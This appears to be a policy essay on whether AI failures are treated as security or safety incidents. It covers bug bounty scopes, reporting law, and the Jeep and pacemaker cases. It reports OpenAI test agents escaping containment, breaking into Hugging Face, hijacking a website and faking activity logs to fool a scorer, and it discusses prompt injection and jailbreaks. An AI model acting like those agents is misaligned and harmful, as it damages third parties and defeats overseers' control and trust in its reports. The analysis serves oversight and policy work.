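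These limits arose because no investigator had legal powers, not because of the safety label. CrowdStrike was also working for OpenAI, as security firms usually do for their clients. When a car fails, NHTSA can demand documents, and the carmaker can't arrange with the agency beforehand to skip certain questions.

### What the law required

California's SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

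This reading is probably right. The break-in injured nobody and fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. The closest category in SB 53 covers models that deceive their developer, since some agents faked parts of their own activity logs. But in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, those agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, not people. The law also requires that the deception materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

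State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, after eight members of Congress wrote to him that its concerns were "hypothetical". OpenAI's leaders opposed it too, but since the attack they have publicly called for a stronger SB 53, Mission Local reports.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable under the EU AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Under the rules, that could apparently happen in at least two ways.

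Whether a break-in must be reported depends partly on the definition of a serious incident. If no one is killed or injured, the break-in has to qualify as something like serious harm to property, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, is clearer about cybersecurity breaches. Meta, which didn't sign, has since disclosed that its AI gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems. A company that hasn't signed has more room to argue that it needn't report such a breach.

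The other is the kind of model involved. The Act's duties mostly apply to models on the market, and it generally exempts research and testing before a model is released. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but it powered only about one in 20 of the agents. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report, even though the damage to Hugging Face would have been about the same.

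OpenAI's decision to notify the AI Office doesn't prove that it had to. A company might report a doubtful case to be safe, especially since the European Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

### California sues

State attorneys general could get involved without an incident report, and a coalition from 15 states demanded more information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The press release says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, which is misleading because the research model was never available to the public.

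California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI, Law360 reported in *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Bonta's office wasn't satisfied with OpenAI's response, which the complaint describes as mostly public information and blog posts, plus redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

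On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI, asking a judge to order the company to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct, which he calls a public nuisance. In Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a company spokesperson objected that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has found, and pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

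The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which don't require the state to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face. Intent would be a serious obstacle under computer-crime law, which generally punishes people who knowingly or intentionally enter a system without permission. A court can't convict a model, and no person directed the agents to break in.

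Bonta's lawyers avoid this difficulty by focusing on what people at OpenAI did before the attack. They argue that talk of "rogue" AI is a distraction, because the company chose to test models it knew were dangerous in an environment it knew, or should have known, was flawed. Like Iowa in its suit over ChatGPT, they also accuse OpenAI of deception, in this case about its safeguards.

### The German website

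In May 2026, autonomous agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, the public didn't learn that the agents were OpenAI's until Reuters reported it. SB 53 didn't cover that incident either.

By the time the story appeared, OpenAI had published two long posts and a technical report about the Hugging Face attack and had discussed it at a security conference. OpenAI wrote in its July 28 update that it had found no other activity as severe or as large. That statement could be true and still omit a smaller, less severe incident, such as a hijacked website.

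In both cases, OpenAI's agents took over something that belonged to someone else. Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed its break-in, so security researchers and reporters were looking for a culprit when OpenAI came forward. But the public didn't learn what had happened to the German website until reporters found out. The owner of a small site may not have a security team that can recognize an AI agent, let alone trace one to its developer.

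### Would another label have changed the response?

Hugging Face needed only the facts of the break-in to respond. It began investigating without knowing whose agents were responsible, and it would have closed the same holes if the intruder had been human. The security label also didn't stop other people from getting involved. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) records the event as an AI malfunction that led to a cyberattack, though it is an automated entry in an incident database and doesn't represent the organization's official view. The event would probably count as both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident under the federal guidance published in October.

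The amount of harm explains some of the differences in response better than the label does. OpenAI described the Hugging Face break-in and the use of the four accounts on other services in the same security update, and the same agents were responsible for both. At Hugging Face, the agents took control of production servers. They only read data in two of the four accounts and used the other two for storage and relaying traffic, so notifying each owner directly was a reasonable response.

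The event fell outside SB 53 because the law requires a death or an injury. Classifying it as "loss of control", one of the law's own categories, would not have changed that, although the emergency office's remark about cybersecurity incidents might suggest that the event was excluded because people had put it in the wrong category. The category may have mattered more in the EU, where the Code of Practice lists cybersecurity breaches. If the agents had escaped and only filled in forms on a public website, OpenAI would have had a much weaker reason to report.

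OpenAI decided much of the rest. It chose to invite METR and Redwood Research, and it decided which questions to exclude and how much to publish. It was under some pressure to be open about Hugging Face, but evidently under less to be open about a German website that few people had heard of.

The label probably made the most difference on July 5, before anyone outside OpenAI knew anything was wrong. OpenAI opened a security incident, and its responders found the flaw, blocked it, told the vendor and restored the service, as security responders should. If they had treated the agents' behavior as the problem, they would have wanted to know why the agents were attacking their own test environment, and they might have kept the tests paused until they knew. Instead, the tests resumed two days later, and some of the agents were inside Hugging Face by the end of that week.

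Poor communication is a competing explanation. OpenAI has written that the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the message board or its significance, though another team had seen signs of it in May. The responders on June 27 knew that agents were behind the activity but still let the test continue. They may have underestimated the danger, which people can do under any label. OpenAI is separately reviewing how it handles what it calls "alignment incidents" in training and testing. On July 5, it could have repaired the server just as quickly but waited to restart the test until someone had investigated the agents' behavior.

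## Who chooses the label, and what do they gain by it?

OpenAI's responders treated the trouble on their server as a security incident before anyone outside the company knew about it. Companies also make this choice in advance, when they publish rules about which flaws outsiders can report as security problems. Many pay for good reports through bug bounty programs. Companies have to write these rules clearly enough for outsiders to follow, so the rules show how a company classifies AI failures when it has no particular failure to defend.

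### What 264 vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities, leaving out those that only install a chatbot on their website. They found no public reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%), not even an email address for security reports. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI in their policies. The first to do so was the travel site Tripadvisor, which in 2018 excluded its AI product from its bounty.

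A flaw is "in scope" if the company will consider it as a vulnerability. The policies that mention AI treat different flaws very differently:

| Kind of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting around authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (reconstructing a private model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
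| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (a false answer given as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern is fairly clear. Companies accept reports of flaws that let someone take data or use permissions they shouldn't have, but are much less willing to accept reports that the model told a user something false or harmful. If nobody planted the pharmacy chatbot's wrong dose, it is a hallucination, and only one policy lists hallucinations as eligible.

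Eight vendors gave the most common reason for excluding a flaw, that it had no demonstrated impact. Seven considered the behavior normal for a language model, five said they couldn't reproduce such flaws reliably, and four thought the risk was low. Two, including OpenAI, said they couldn't patch the flaws directly. Most of these objections follow from the assumptions behind coordinated disclosure, which works best for a bug that an engineer can reproduce and repair.

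Google had a different objection to jailbreaks, reasoning that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That makes sense if the user is a prankster who wants the chatbot to swear, because nobody else sees the result. It doesn't work for the father, because the harm occurs in his own session. The rule is based on the assumption that the user is the attacker, so it doesn't cover users who are victims.

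Bounty programs nearly always cover model extraction, which harms the company itself. Google explained that models often contain sensitive intellectual property. The scope of a bounty is therefore a poor guide to which flaws hurt the public most, though there is nothing improper about a company paying to protect its own property.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with about 320 public incidents involving these vendors from the AI Incident Database. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the incidents, misinformation for 15%, and failures or limitations of the AI systems for 25%. Yet only about 5% of the vendors accepted reports about content safety. OpenAI appeared in more of the misinformation cases than any other company, while its policy put such errors "strictly out of scope". It also had the most popular chatbot, which would partly explain its number of cases.

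The paper's summary that "most public incidents concern content safety" is a little strong, since the two content categories add up to 41%. The database also relies heavily on news reports, which are more likely to cover a chatbot's racist answer than a data leak that the company quietly fixed. The mismatch is probably real, but the data gives only a rough idea of its size.

A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still fix AI flaws. The largest group in the study, 115 vendors, hadn't updated their policies to cover AI. One of them, the code editor company Cursor, had patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run code of the attacker's choice. Cursor didn't need a special category for AI because running an attacker's code on someone's machine is a vulnerability under any security policy. No such existing category covers an AI system that gives a wrong dose.

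### What the rules cover in 2026

The study followed policies until August 2025, and the largest developers have changed their rules since. Google used to handle many AI flaws under a program for "abuse risks". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define these as product features that can cause unexpected damage when people use them in unexpected ways. For example, a social network might let users look up their contacts, which is harmless until a spammer looks up millions of people. The rules argue that Google should often protect such features against large-scale misuse rather than disable them.

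In October 2025 Google moved the AI flaws into their own program. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues are outside the program's scope. But the program pays for attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive data, so a prompt injection that did either would apparently still qualify. Google seems to sort these attacks by their effects, whatever technique the attacker used.

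Google wants people to report bad content through the feedback feature inside each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that this feature records the model's version and the user's context, which the safety teams need to diagnose the behavior and retrain the model. That's a good engineering reason, but people who report through a feedback button usually aren't promised a timetable for a response, whereas 65% of the policies in the study that mention AI gave one.

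OpenAI made the biggest change. At the time of the study, it was one of eight vendors that sent AI problems to a separate channel without a reward. In March 2026 it launched a Safety Bug Bounty for flaws that pose a real risk of harm or abuse but don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). Its safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, so a researcher who picks the wrong program doesn't have to start again. This is the simplest of the four companies' solutions to the problem of choosing a label before anyone knows the cause.

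The program is narrower than its name suggests. It covers agents that an attacker hijacks, agents that take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around its account restrictions. Much of that list involves an adversary or the company's own secrets. A hijacking must also work at least half the time to qualify. A planted instruction that changed the dose in one reply out of 200 would not meet that threshold, even though it could mislead many parents if the chatbot were popular.

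OpenAI may reward reports of other flaws case by case if the flaws lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The wrong dose might qualify, because a developer could make the chatbot check a drug reference. A tendency to flatter people probably wouldn't, since it has no discrete fix. OpenAI now pays for reports of a wider range of harms, but it still prefers problems that resemble software bugs.

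A policy dated May 2026 limits Anthropic's main bounty to the company's infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of scope, and the company asks people to report them by email to a separate address.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers between $250 and $30,000 for a security flaw in its Copilot assistant. Content problems don't qualify, though researchers can report them on the same form by selecting "AI derived harm". Microsoft also rates the severity of security flaws, and an attack that steals another user's data without the user clicking anything is "critical". It marks content problems, such as an answer that encourages suicide, only as in or out of scope for investigation. The company describes this as an emerging area and invites reports about harm to society.

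The wrong dose might not fit Microsoft's content categories either. The nearest is "information integrity", which covers false material created with intent to deceive, but no one intends to deceive when a chatbot gets a number wrong. The list isn't exhaustive, so Microsoft could investigate anyway.

In December 2025 Microsoft extended its bug bounties to all its products and even to third-party code, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update*. The company now pays for flaws in many more places but not for more kinds of harm, since its Copilot rules, last revised in April 2026, still exclude content.

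Developers pay for some jailbreaks, mostly through invitation-only programs. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) asked selected researchers to find one prompt that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for "universal" jailbreaks that could expose weaknesses in areas such as chemical and biological weapons. It started another invitation-only program in May 2025, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Developers therefore treat a jailbreak as a bug worth paying for when the forbidden material is dangerous enough, and usually treat other jailbreaks as feedback.

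### What a company gains from a narrow scope

The obvious gain for a company is lower costs. Suppose 1,000 people a day each reported one bad answer from Copilot, and Microsoft paid its minimum bounty of $250 for each. It would spend $250,000 a day. In about ten weeks, that would match Microsoft's total bounties for one recent year, which ITPro puts at more than $17 million. Companies could pay for patterns of error instead of single answers, but someone would still have to read the reports.

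A narrow scope also lets the company avoid committing to a fix. Once it accepts a flaw as a vulnerability, the reporter expects a fix and may publish the flaw if none arrives. OpenAI and Google have both acknowledged that they can't fully fix some model flaws. Calling these flaws something else is honest in a way, because it avoids a promise the companies couldn't keep. But it also means they sell a product with known faults that the complaints process isn't designed to remove.

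On the other hand, the security label gives companies some control over what researchers publish. In its policy, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a vulnerability until it has confirmed in writing that they may, and promises not to sue those who follow the policy in good faith. The policy places jailbreaks outside the program, so it's unclear how far either term applies to them. Anthropic may lose its say over when a jailbreak is published, and the researcher may lose the legal protection.

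The rewards and promises attached to a category matter more than its name. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's own testers, puts prompt injection and data theft under "security", and hate speech, self-harm and child abuse material under "safety". The company's classification for outside researchers calls most of the safety group "content-related issues". The two documents divide the harms in nearly the same way, and Microsoft pays only for reports on the security side.

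A company may also prefer the security label when it wants to be seen as responding to an attack. OpenAI used the label when its models broke into Hugging Face. Facebook preferred to avoid the label in 2018.

### "No systems were infiltrated"

In 2014 the psychologist Aleksandr Kogan ran a personality quiz on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed his app, which collected data about them and their friends, as Facebook then allowed. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook later estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people.

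The *New York Times* and the *Observer* published the story in March 2018. Paul Grewal, a senior Facebook lawyer, responded that calling it a data breach was "completely false". He argued that everyone involved had consented, that nobody had stolen passwords, and that "no systems were infiltrated".

This was mostly right as a description of computer security. Kogan had used an interface that Facebook built for app developers, much as a jailbreaker uses the text box that a chatbot's developer provides. The claim about consent was weak, because most of the 87 million people had never seen the quiz and had agreed only in the sense that their privacy settings let friends' apps collect their data.

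Facebook probably gained very little from the wording. US breach-notification laws mostly apply when someone obtains particular kinds of data, such as Social Security or bank card numbers, without authorization. Lists of the pages people liked generally weren't covered, so Facebook would have had little duty to notify anyone even if Grewal had called the affair a breach.

It also did not protect Facebook from regulators or lawsuits, none of which depended on anyone having broken into a computer. Britain's Information Commissioner fined the company £500,000 under data protection law. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion, largely for violating an earlier order about its privacy promises. It paid the Securities and Exchange Commission another $100 million for telling investors that data might be misused when it knew that misuse had already happened. Users later settled a class action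 for $725 million.

Facebook gained more from how it handled the matter before it became widely known. It learned about the transfer from a *Guardian* article in December 2015, treated it as a developer breaking the rules, removed the app and asked for assurances that the data was gone. A company that finds an intruder in its systems usually calls in investigators and considers whom to notify, but Facebook could decide that a broken contract required neither step. It didn't tell affected users until April 2018.

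The FTC's settlement closed part of this gap. Facebook must now report to the agency within 30 days of confirming that an outside developer obtained or used the data of 500 or more people in violation of Facebook's rules. The duty applies whether or not anyone calls the event a breach.

### Two governments rename their institutes

Governments choose labels for whole organizations. In November 2023, Britain set up its AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, and the United States created its own inside NIST, the federal standards agency. In February 2025, the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute. That June, the US Commerce Department renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name it kept until 2026.

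| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stated work in 2023 | Testing for dangerous capabilities and loss of control, and for effects on society such as biased output, manipulation and psychological harm | Standards for the safety, security and testing of models, and for authenticating AI-generated content |
| Dropped in 2025 | Bias and freedom of speech as areas of focus | "Safety" in the name; authentication of content no longer appeared among the announced tasks |
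| Kept | Testing models for help with weapons and cyberattacks; research on loss of control | Voluntary testing agreements with developers; work on cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Added | A team on criminal misuse, working with the interior ministry | Assessments of foreign models, including hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence" |

It was too early to judge the British announcement within a few days, but critics had reason to worry. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) argued that the institute would now deal only with harms that have a clear perpetrator. The advocacy group compared this to asking who is flying a plane without checking whether the plane is sound. It feared that nobody would look for models that malfunction on their own in a power grid or a financial market. It also observed that Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both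 safety and security, so a Chinese institute wouldn't face quite the same choice of name.

The institute's later work was broader than feared. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, a problem that can arise without anyone misusing AI. Its researchers also continued to study how chatbots change people's political opinions. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, had said that the institute's work wouldn't change, and he was largely right about the most technical risks. Work on bias fared worse because the government had said the institute would not focus on it.

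The American change in language went further. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from its instructions to partner researchers, and had asked them to reduce "ideological bias" instead. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the center's new name in June, he complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but most of the tasks he gave the center were about national security.

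The center also kept working on content. When it evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025, it tested how easily attackers could hijack them and counted misleading statements that matched the Chinese Communist Party's positions. It found four times as many in DeepSeek's models as in the American models it used for comparison. The center could still study false political statements when they could be treated as foreign influence.

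Both organizations probably gained some political protection. Vice President JD Vance had told an international summit in February 2025 that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety, and an institute with those words in its name was vulnerable to cuts. The new names allowed specialists to keep testing whether models could help people make biological weapons. But the change also meant that researchers who studied discrimination had to justify their work differently or find another employer.

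### Election falsehoods as a cyber problem

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, is a longer-running example of a security body taking on content. Russia interfered in the 2016 US election through both hacking and false posts on social media. The government designated election systems as critical infrastructure in January 2017, and CISA, founded the next year, helped local officials protect voter databases and counting machines.

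The agency also worked on falsehoods about voting. In 2020 it ran a website called Rumor Control that corrected false claims about how elections worked. Local officials sent it posts they believed were false, and it forwarded them to the platforms, which decided what to do. This work is connected to security because a false message about when polls close can keep people from voting as effectively as a crashed computer. The agency's next director, Jen Easterly, took the idea further in 2021, when she described "our cognitive infrastructure" as the most critical kind. If infrastructure includes what people think, there are few obvious limits on what a cybersecurity agency can work on.

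The backlash began after the 2020 vote. CISA and its partners called the election the most secure in American history, and President Trump fired its director, Chris Krebs, within days. Republicans in Congress later accused the agency of censorship. Two states and several social media users sued, and lower courts restricted what CISA and other agencies could say to platforms. In 2024 the Supreme Court reversed those orders because the plaintiffs hadn't shown they had a right to sue. It didn't decide whether the officials had pressured platforms unlawfully.

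In February 2025, under the new Trump administration, CISA put election staff on leave and paused its election-security work for a review. It also stopped funding a center through which election offices shared warnings of cyberattacks. The center's ordinary defensive work had never been the main complaint, but the government had put content work and computer security in the same agency, which gave its opponents a reason to cut both.

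### When security justifies exceptions

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde offer a theory of why officials call something a security issue. An issue becomes one, they argue, when someone with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a state or a way of life. The speaker then argues that normal politics is too slow and that the danger justifies exceptional measures, such as secrecy or limits on rights. They call this process "securitization".

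Making this argument securitizes a problem only if the relevant audience accepts it and tolerates measures it would otherwise have refused. People may securitize a mostly imaginary threat or not securitize a real one. The three scholars generally thought problems were better handled through ordinary politics, where opponents can question both the threat and the remedy.

CISA seems to have tried to label falsehoods a security threat, and part of its audience rejected the label. Many election officials welcomed the help, but many Republicans came to see the agency itself as a threat to free speech. The theory fits this case imperfectly, because a website and some forwarded complaints are hardly emergency powers. It fits bug bounties even less well. When Microsoft calls a flaw a security vulnerability, the result is a form, a severity rating and perhaps a payment, all of which are routine.

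The White House task force's demand for immediate incident reports is a closer match. The task force justified the demand by citing national security, not any law. If developers comply for long, it will have used that justification to get reports that Congress hadn't required.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that appeals to national security let developers escape safety standards that other dangerous technologies have to meet.

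Even during the arms race with the Soviet Union, engineers tried to establish how much risk from nuclear power the public would accept before declaring a reactor safe enough. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of the everyday risks that people already accept. He thought experts should estimate the risk and a democratic society should decide how much of it to tolerate.

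No government has set a comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West contend that AI companies and some AI safety groups have filled the gap by arguing that the United States must adopt AI quickly to stay ahead of China. The armed forces may then accept a model on weaker evidence than they would demand for other equipment. If the model is unreliable or easy to attack, a decision defended on security grounds makes the country less secure.

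Part of their case relies on the poor performance of AI systems, and that part has become dated since April 2025. The argument about thresholds doesn't depend on poor performance, because even a very capable model can fail too often for a weapons system, and someone has to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

Starr's work also helps explain which harms a security body is likely to miss. He distinguished the risk of one event killing many people from the risk of any one person dying, and thought military organizations gave too much weight to the first. California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident reflects a similar concern with mass-casualty events. A chatbot that poisons one child in each of 50 towns would do about as much harm, but not in a single incident.

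Defenders of the security approach reply that security agencies have staff, legal powers and a habit of acting quickly. Some of the work would also be hard to do anywhere else. For example, a tester may need secret information to judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a tool that detects such conversations, and no consumer regulator could have taken that agency's place. The Hugging Face break-in also showed that security teams can start work much sooner than a court or legislature.

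This is a strong reply for weapons and intrusions, but it doesn't justify sending every serious AI failure to a security agency. The agency's secret knowledge doesn't help when an AI system gets the dose of children's paracetamol wrong, because the correct dose is printed on the box. A medicines regulator would know better what to test, and it could warn parents without first having to identify an attacker.

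## What happens when one failure is both a security flaw and a safety defect?

An attacker who hacks a car's controls or a pacemaker could kill someone, so security teams and product regulators have sometimes had to deal with the same flaw. Two cases from the 2010s, neither involving AI, are well documented. In both, the security custom of keeping a flaw secret conflicted with the product-safety rule that owners should be told about a danger.

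### The Jeep with an open port

In January 2014, a contractor testing Fiat Chrysler's vehicles found that some of their touch-screen radios had an open communications port that accepted commands from strangers. FCA US (2015), the company's American subsidiary, wrote in a chronology for NHTSA that the radio's supplier immediately began working on a fix. Some new cars had the fix from July 2014, but owners of older cars waited another year.

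Two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, contacted the company that October, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible*. They could break into a Jeep's radio remotely and, through it, reach the transmission and brakes. They also told the company they would present their work at a conference in August 2015. Most of the response came over 11 days in July 2015.

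| July 2015 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 | Fiat Chrysler approves a free software update, without a recall |
| 15 | It tells NHTSA about the flaw |
| 16 | It releases the update |
| 20 | NHTSA receives the researchers' report |
| 21 | *Wired* publishes an article about the hack; NHTSA asks for a recall |
| 23 | The cellular provider, Sprint, blocks the port nationwide; Fiat Chrysler agrees to a recall |
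| 24 | The company announces the recall of about 1.4 million vehicles; NHTSA begins checking the remedy |

For a *Wired* article, Miller and Valasek cut the Jeep's transmission while the writer was driving it on an interstate highway. Levin (2015) points out in *More disturbing details about the Jeep hack* that the update notice owners had received a few days earlier didn't explain that hackers could control the car.

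Fiat Chrysler had known about the flaw for 18 months when it told NHTSA. It didn't consider the flaw a safety defect, so it believed the five-day reporting deadline had never started, according to Claims Journal's *Fiat Chrysler Didn’t Notify Regulators About Hack Risk for 18 Months* (2015). It kept this view even while conducting the recall, though the view didn't affect the repair owners got. In *Unhacking the hack* (2015), FCA US told the public, "There is no defect". But its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, used the standard recall wording that the company "has decided that a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety, exists".

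Sprint's change addressed the most urgent problem by removing the known long-range danger without owners having to do anything. NHTSA's recall process was slower and more thorough. Fiat Chrysler mailed owners a USB drive with the update and had to report its progress. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 537,305 vehicles (38%) as remedied by October 2015 and nearly 99% by July 2017.

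NHTSA also investigated whether the remedy worked and whether the radio's supplier had sold similar units to other carmakers, according to its *ODI Resume* (2015). During the investigation, Fiat Chrysler recalled another 7,810 vehicles. The agency's closing summary, *Ram Defect Investigation RQ15004*, records 30 complaints that owners linked to possible hacking, 26 of them submitted after the *Wired* article, but NHTSA confirmed none of the 30.

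The researchers had been patient by the standards of vulnerability disclosure. They waited about nine months, and the company released its update before the article appeared. But recall standards called for telling drivers about the open port in early 2014. Fiat Chrysler objected to the researchers publishing "how-to" information that could help criminals, whereas Miller and Valasek thought their code would help carmakers learn to block such attacks. The company had a reasonable point about the code, but it could have warned drivers without publishing it.

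NHTSA later made the company's argument harder to repeat. In a bulletin on automated safety technology, the agency stated that if engineers know the cause of a software hazard, a defect exists even if the software hasn't failed yet (NHTSA, 2016). It postponed detailed guidance on cybersecurity but wrote that the subject was within its authority.

### A bet against a pacemaker company

The security firm MedSec found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. It took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bet St. Jude's shares would fall, rather than first reporting them privately to the company (Newmarker, 2016, *St. Jude Medical Could Have a Major Cybersecurity Problem*). Muddy Waters published a report on August 25, 2016, and the shares fell by as much as 10% that day.

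Muddy Waters left the technical details out of its report, but security expert Joshua Corman worried that readers could still learn enough from it to reproduce the flaws. "If profit was the goal it may come at the cost of safety," he said in Security Ledger's *The Big Short* (2016). Omitting details also made the claims harder to check. University of Michigan researchers said the report hadn't proved that the flaws existed (Pressman, 2016, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*).

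St. Jude sued both firms for defamation. The cryptographer Matthew Green joined a team that independently confirmed some of the flaws that autumn. He writes in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical* that the lawsuit was part of the reason he hadn't been able to describe the work. Patients therefore had a frightening report from a firm with a financial interest in causing alarm, a denial from the manufacturer, and little information from anyone neutral.

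In January 2017, the FDA and a federal response team for industrial systems confirmed flaws in the home transmitter that communicates with St. Jude's heart implants. *FDA, DHS Find Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Heart Devices* (Mezher, 2017) reports that St. Jude, which Abbott had just bought, released a patch for the worst of these flaws. That August, Abbott recalled about 465,000 pacemakers in the US to update their software.

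Nobody needed to have a pacemaker removed, and the FDA advised against removal (Morris, 2017). The update took about three minutes at a clinic. But CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) warned that a failed update could, in the worst case, stop the device from working. Based on earlier updates, the FDA estimated that chance at 0.003%, or about 14 of the 465,000 pacemakers. Since no attacks on patients were known, the advisory suggested discussing the update at the next regular appointment. Security teams usually want everyone to patch immediately, but here a doctor might reasonably tell a patient to wait.

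The security scores were also a poor guide to the danger. A patient whose heart depends on a pacemaker needs it, above all, to keep working. Yet a flaw that let a nearby attacker drain a pacemaker's battery scored only 5.3 out of 10, partly because it affected availability but not confidentiality or integrity.

A private report from MedSec to St. Jude might not have worked well either. St. Jude had paid for an outside security assessment in April 2014, and the FDA later found that the company's own risk ratings misrepresented the results, making unacceptable risks look acceptable. The assessment had identified a universal unlock code in the company's defibrillators as a hazard, but St. Jude counted the code only as a safety measure, for communicating with the device in an emergency.

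The FDA gave these findings in a warning letter, *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.)* (2017). It also objected that the company had released the transmitter patch about four weeks before approving the formal file for the problem, and hadn't confirmed that the fix was effective and safe. A security team might have praised the company for moving quickly. In the same letter, the FDA criticized St. Jude's handling of an ordinary battery defect that it connected to a death, whereas the hacking flaws had no known victims.

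### Controlled and uncontrolled risk

The FDA published draft general guidance on such flaws in January 2016, before the Muddy Waters report, and issued the final version, *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), that December. The guidance isn't binding, but it explains when the agency intends to enforce its reporting requirements.

The device maker first estimates how easily someone could exploit the vulnerability, then how badly a patient could be hurt, on a scale from temporary discomfort to death. It must use both estimates to decide whether the risk of patient harm is "controlled", meaning acceptably low, or "uncontrolled". If the same coding error let an attacker make a thermometer inaccurate or make an insulin pump give the wrong dose, the risk could be controlled for the thermometer but uncontrolled for the pump.

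If the risk is controlled, the maker can treat the fix as a routine update and generally doesn't have to report it. If the risk is uncontrolled, the maker must report it to the FDA unless it meets four conditions:

- It knows of no deaths or serious injuries connected with the flaw.
- Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, it tells customers, gives them interim protections and makes a plan for a fix.
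- Within 60 days, it distributes a fix that brings the risk down to an acceptable level.
- It belongs to an organization that shares information about threats to medical devices, and sends that organization its customer notices.

This is a sensible compromise between an embargo and a recall. Customers can hear about the danger a month before a fix exists, but the maker doesn't have to publish instructions for the attack. A maker that acts quickly also avoids some paperwork.

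"Patient harm" covers only physical harm, so if an attacker could read patients' records but not change them, the risk would normally count as controlled under the guidance. The FDA leaves privacy to another part of the health department, which enforces HIPAA, the federal medical-privacy law.

The weak point is that manufacturers rate their own flaws. The FDA inspected St. Jude and found that the company's ratings had been wrong for years.

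### Adapting the rule to general-purpose AI

A company that makes insulin pumps knows what its product is for, so it can estimate what happens when a pump fails. The developer of a general-purpose model can't do this for every customer. The same vulnerability to hidden instructions might spoil a birthday invitation in one product and change a child's dose in a pharmacy's chatbot. The pharmacy would have to rate the danger of its own chatbot, and the developer would have to tell it about the flaw soon enough for the rating to be useful.

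Nobody can reliably block prompt injection, so repairing the model within the 60-day deadline looks impossible. But the FDA sometimes accepts a lasting safeguard outside the device instead of a repair. For an AI agent, that might mean removing its access to email or requiring a person to approve every cancellation. The company would have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable, but it would not have to claim that it had fixed the model.

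The rule would also need to count harms such as exposed records, or at least name the authority that handles them. A regulator would need the power to inspect companies' ratings. Finally, the rule would have to cover harmful errors that nobody exploits. The FDA has separate reporting rules for devices that malfunction by themselves, so it can learn of a wrong dose from a pump whether or not an attacker caused it.

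### A clinic's agent obeys a web page

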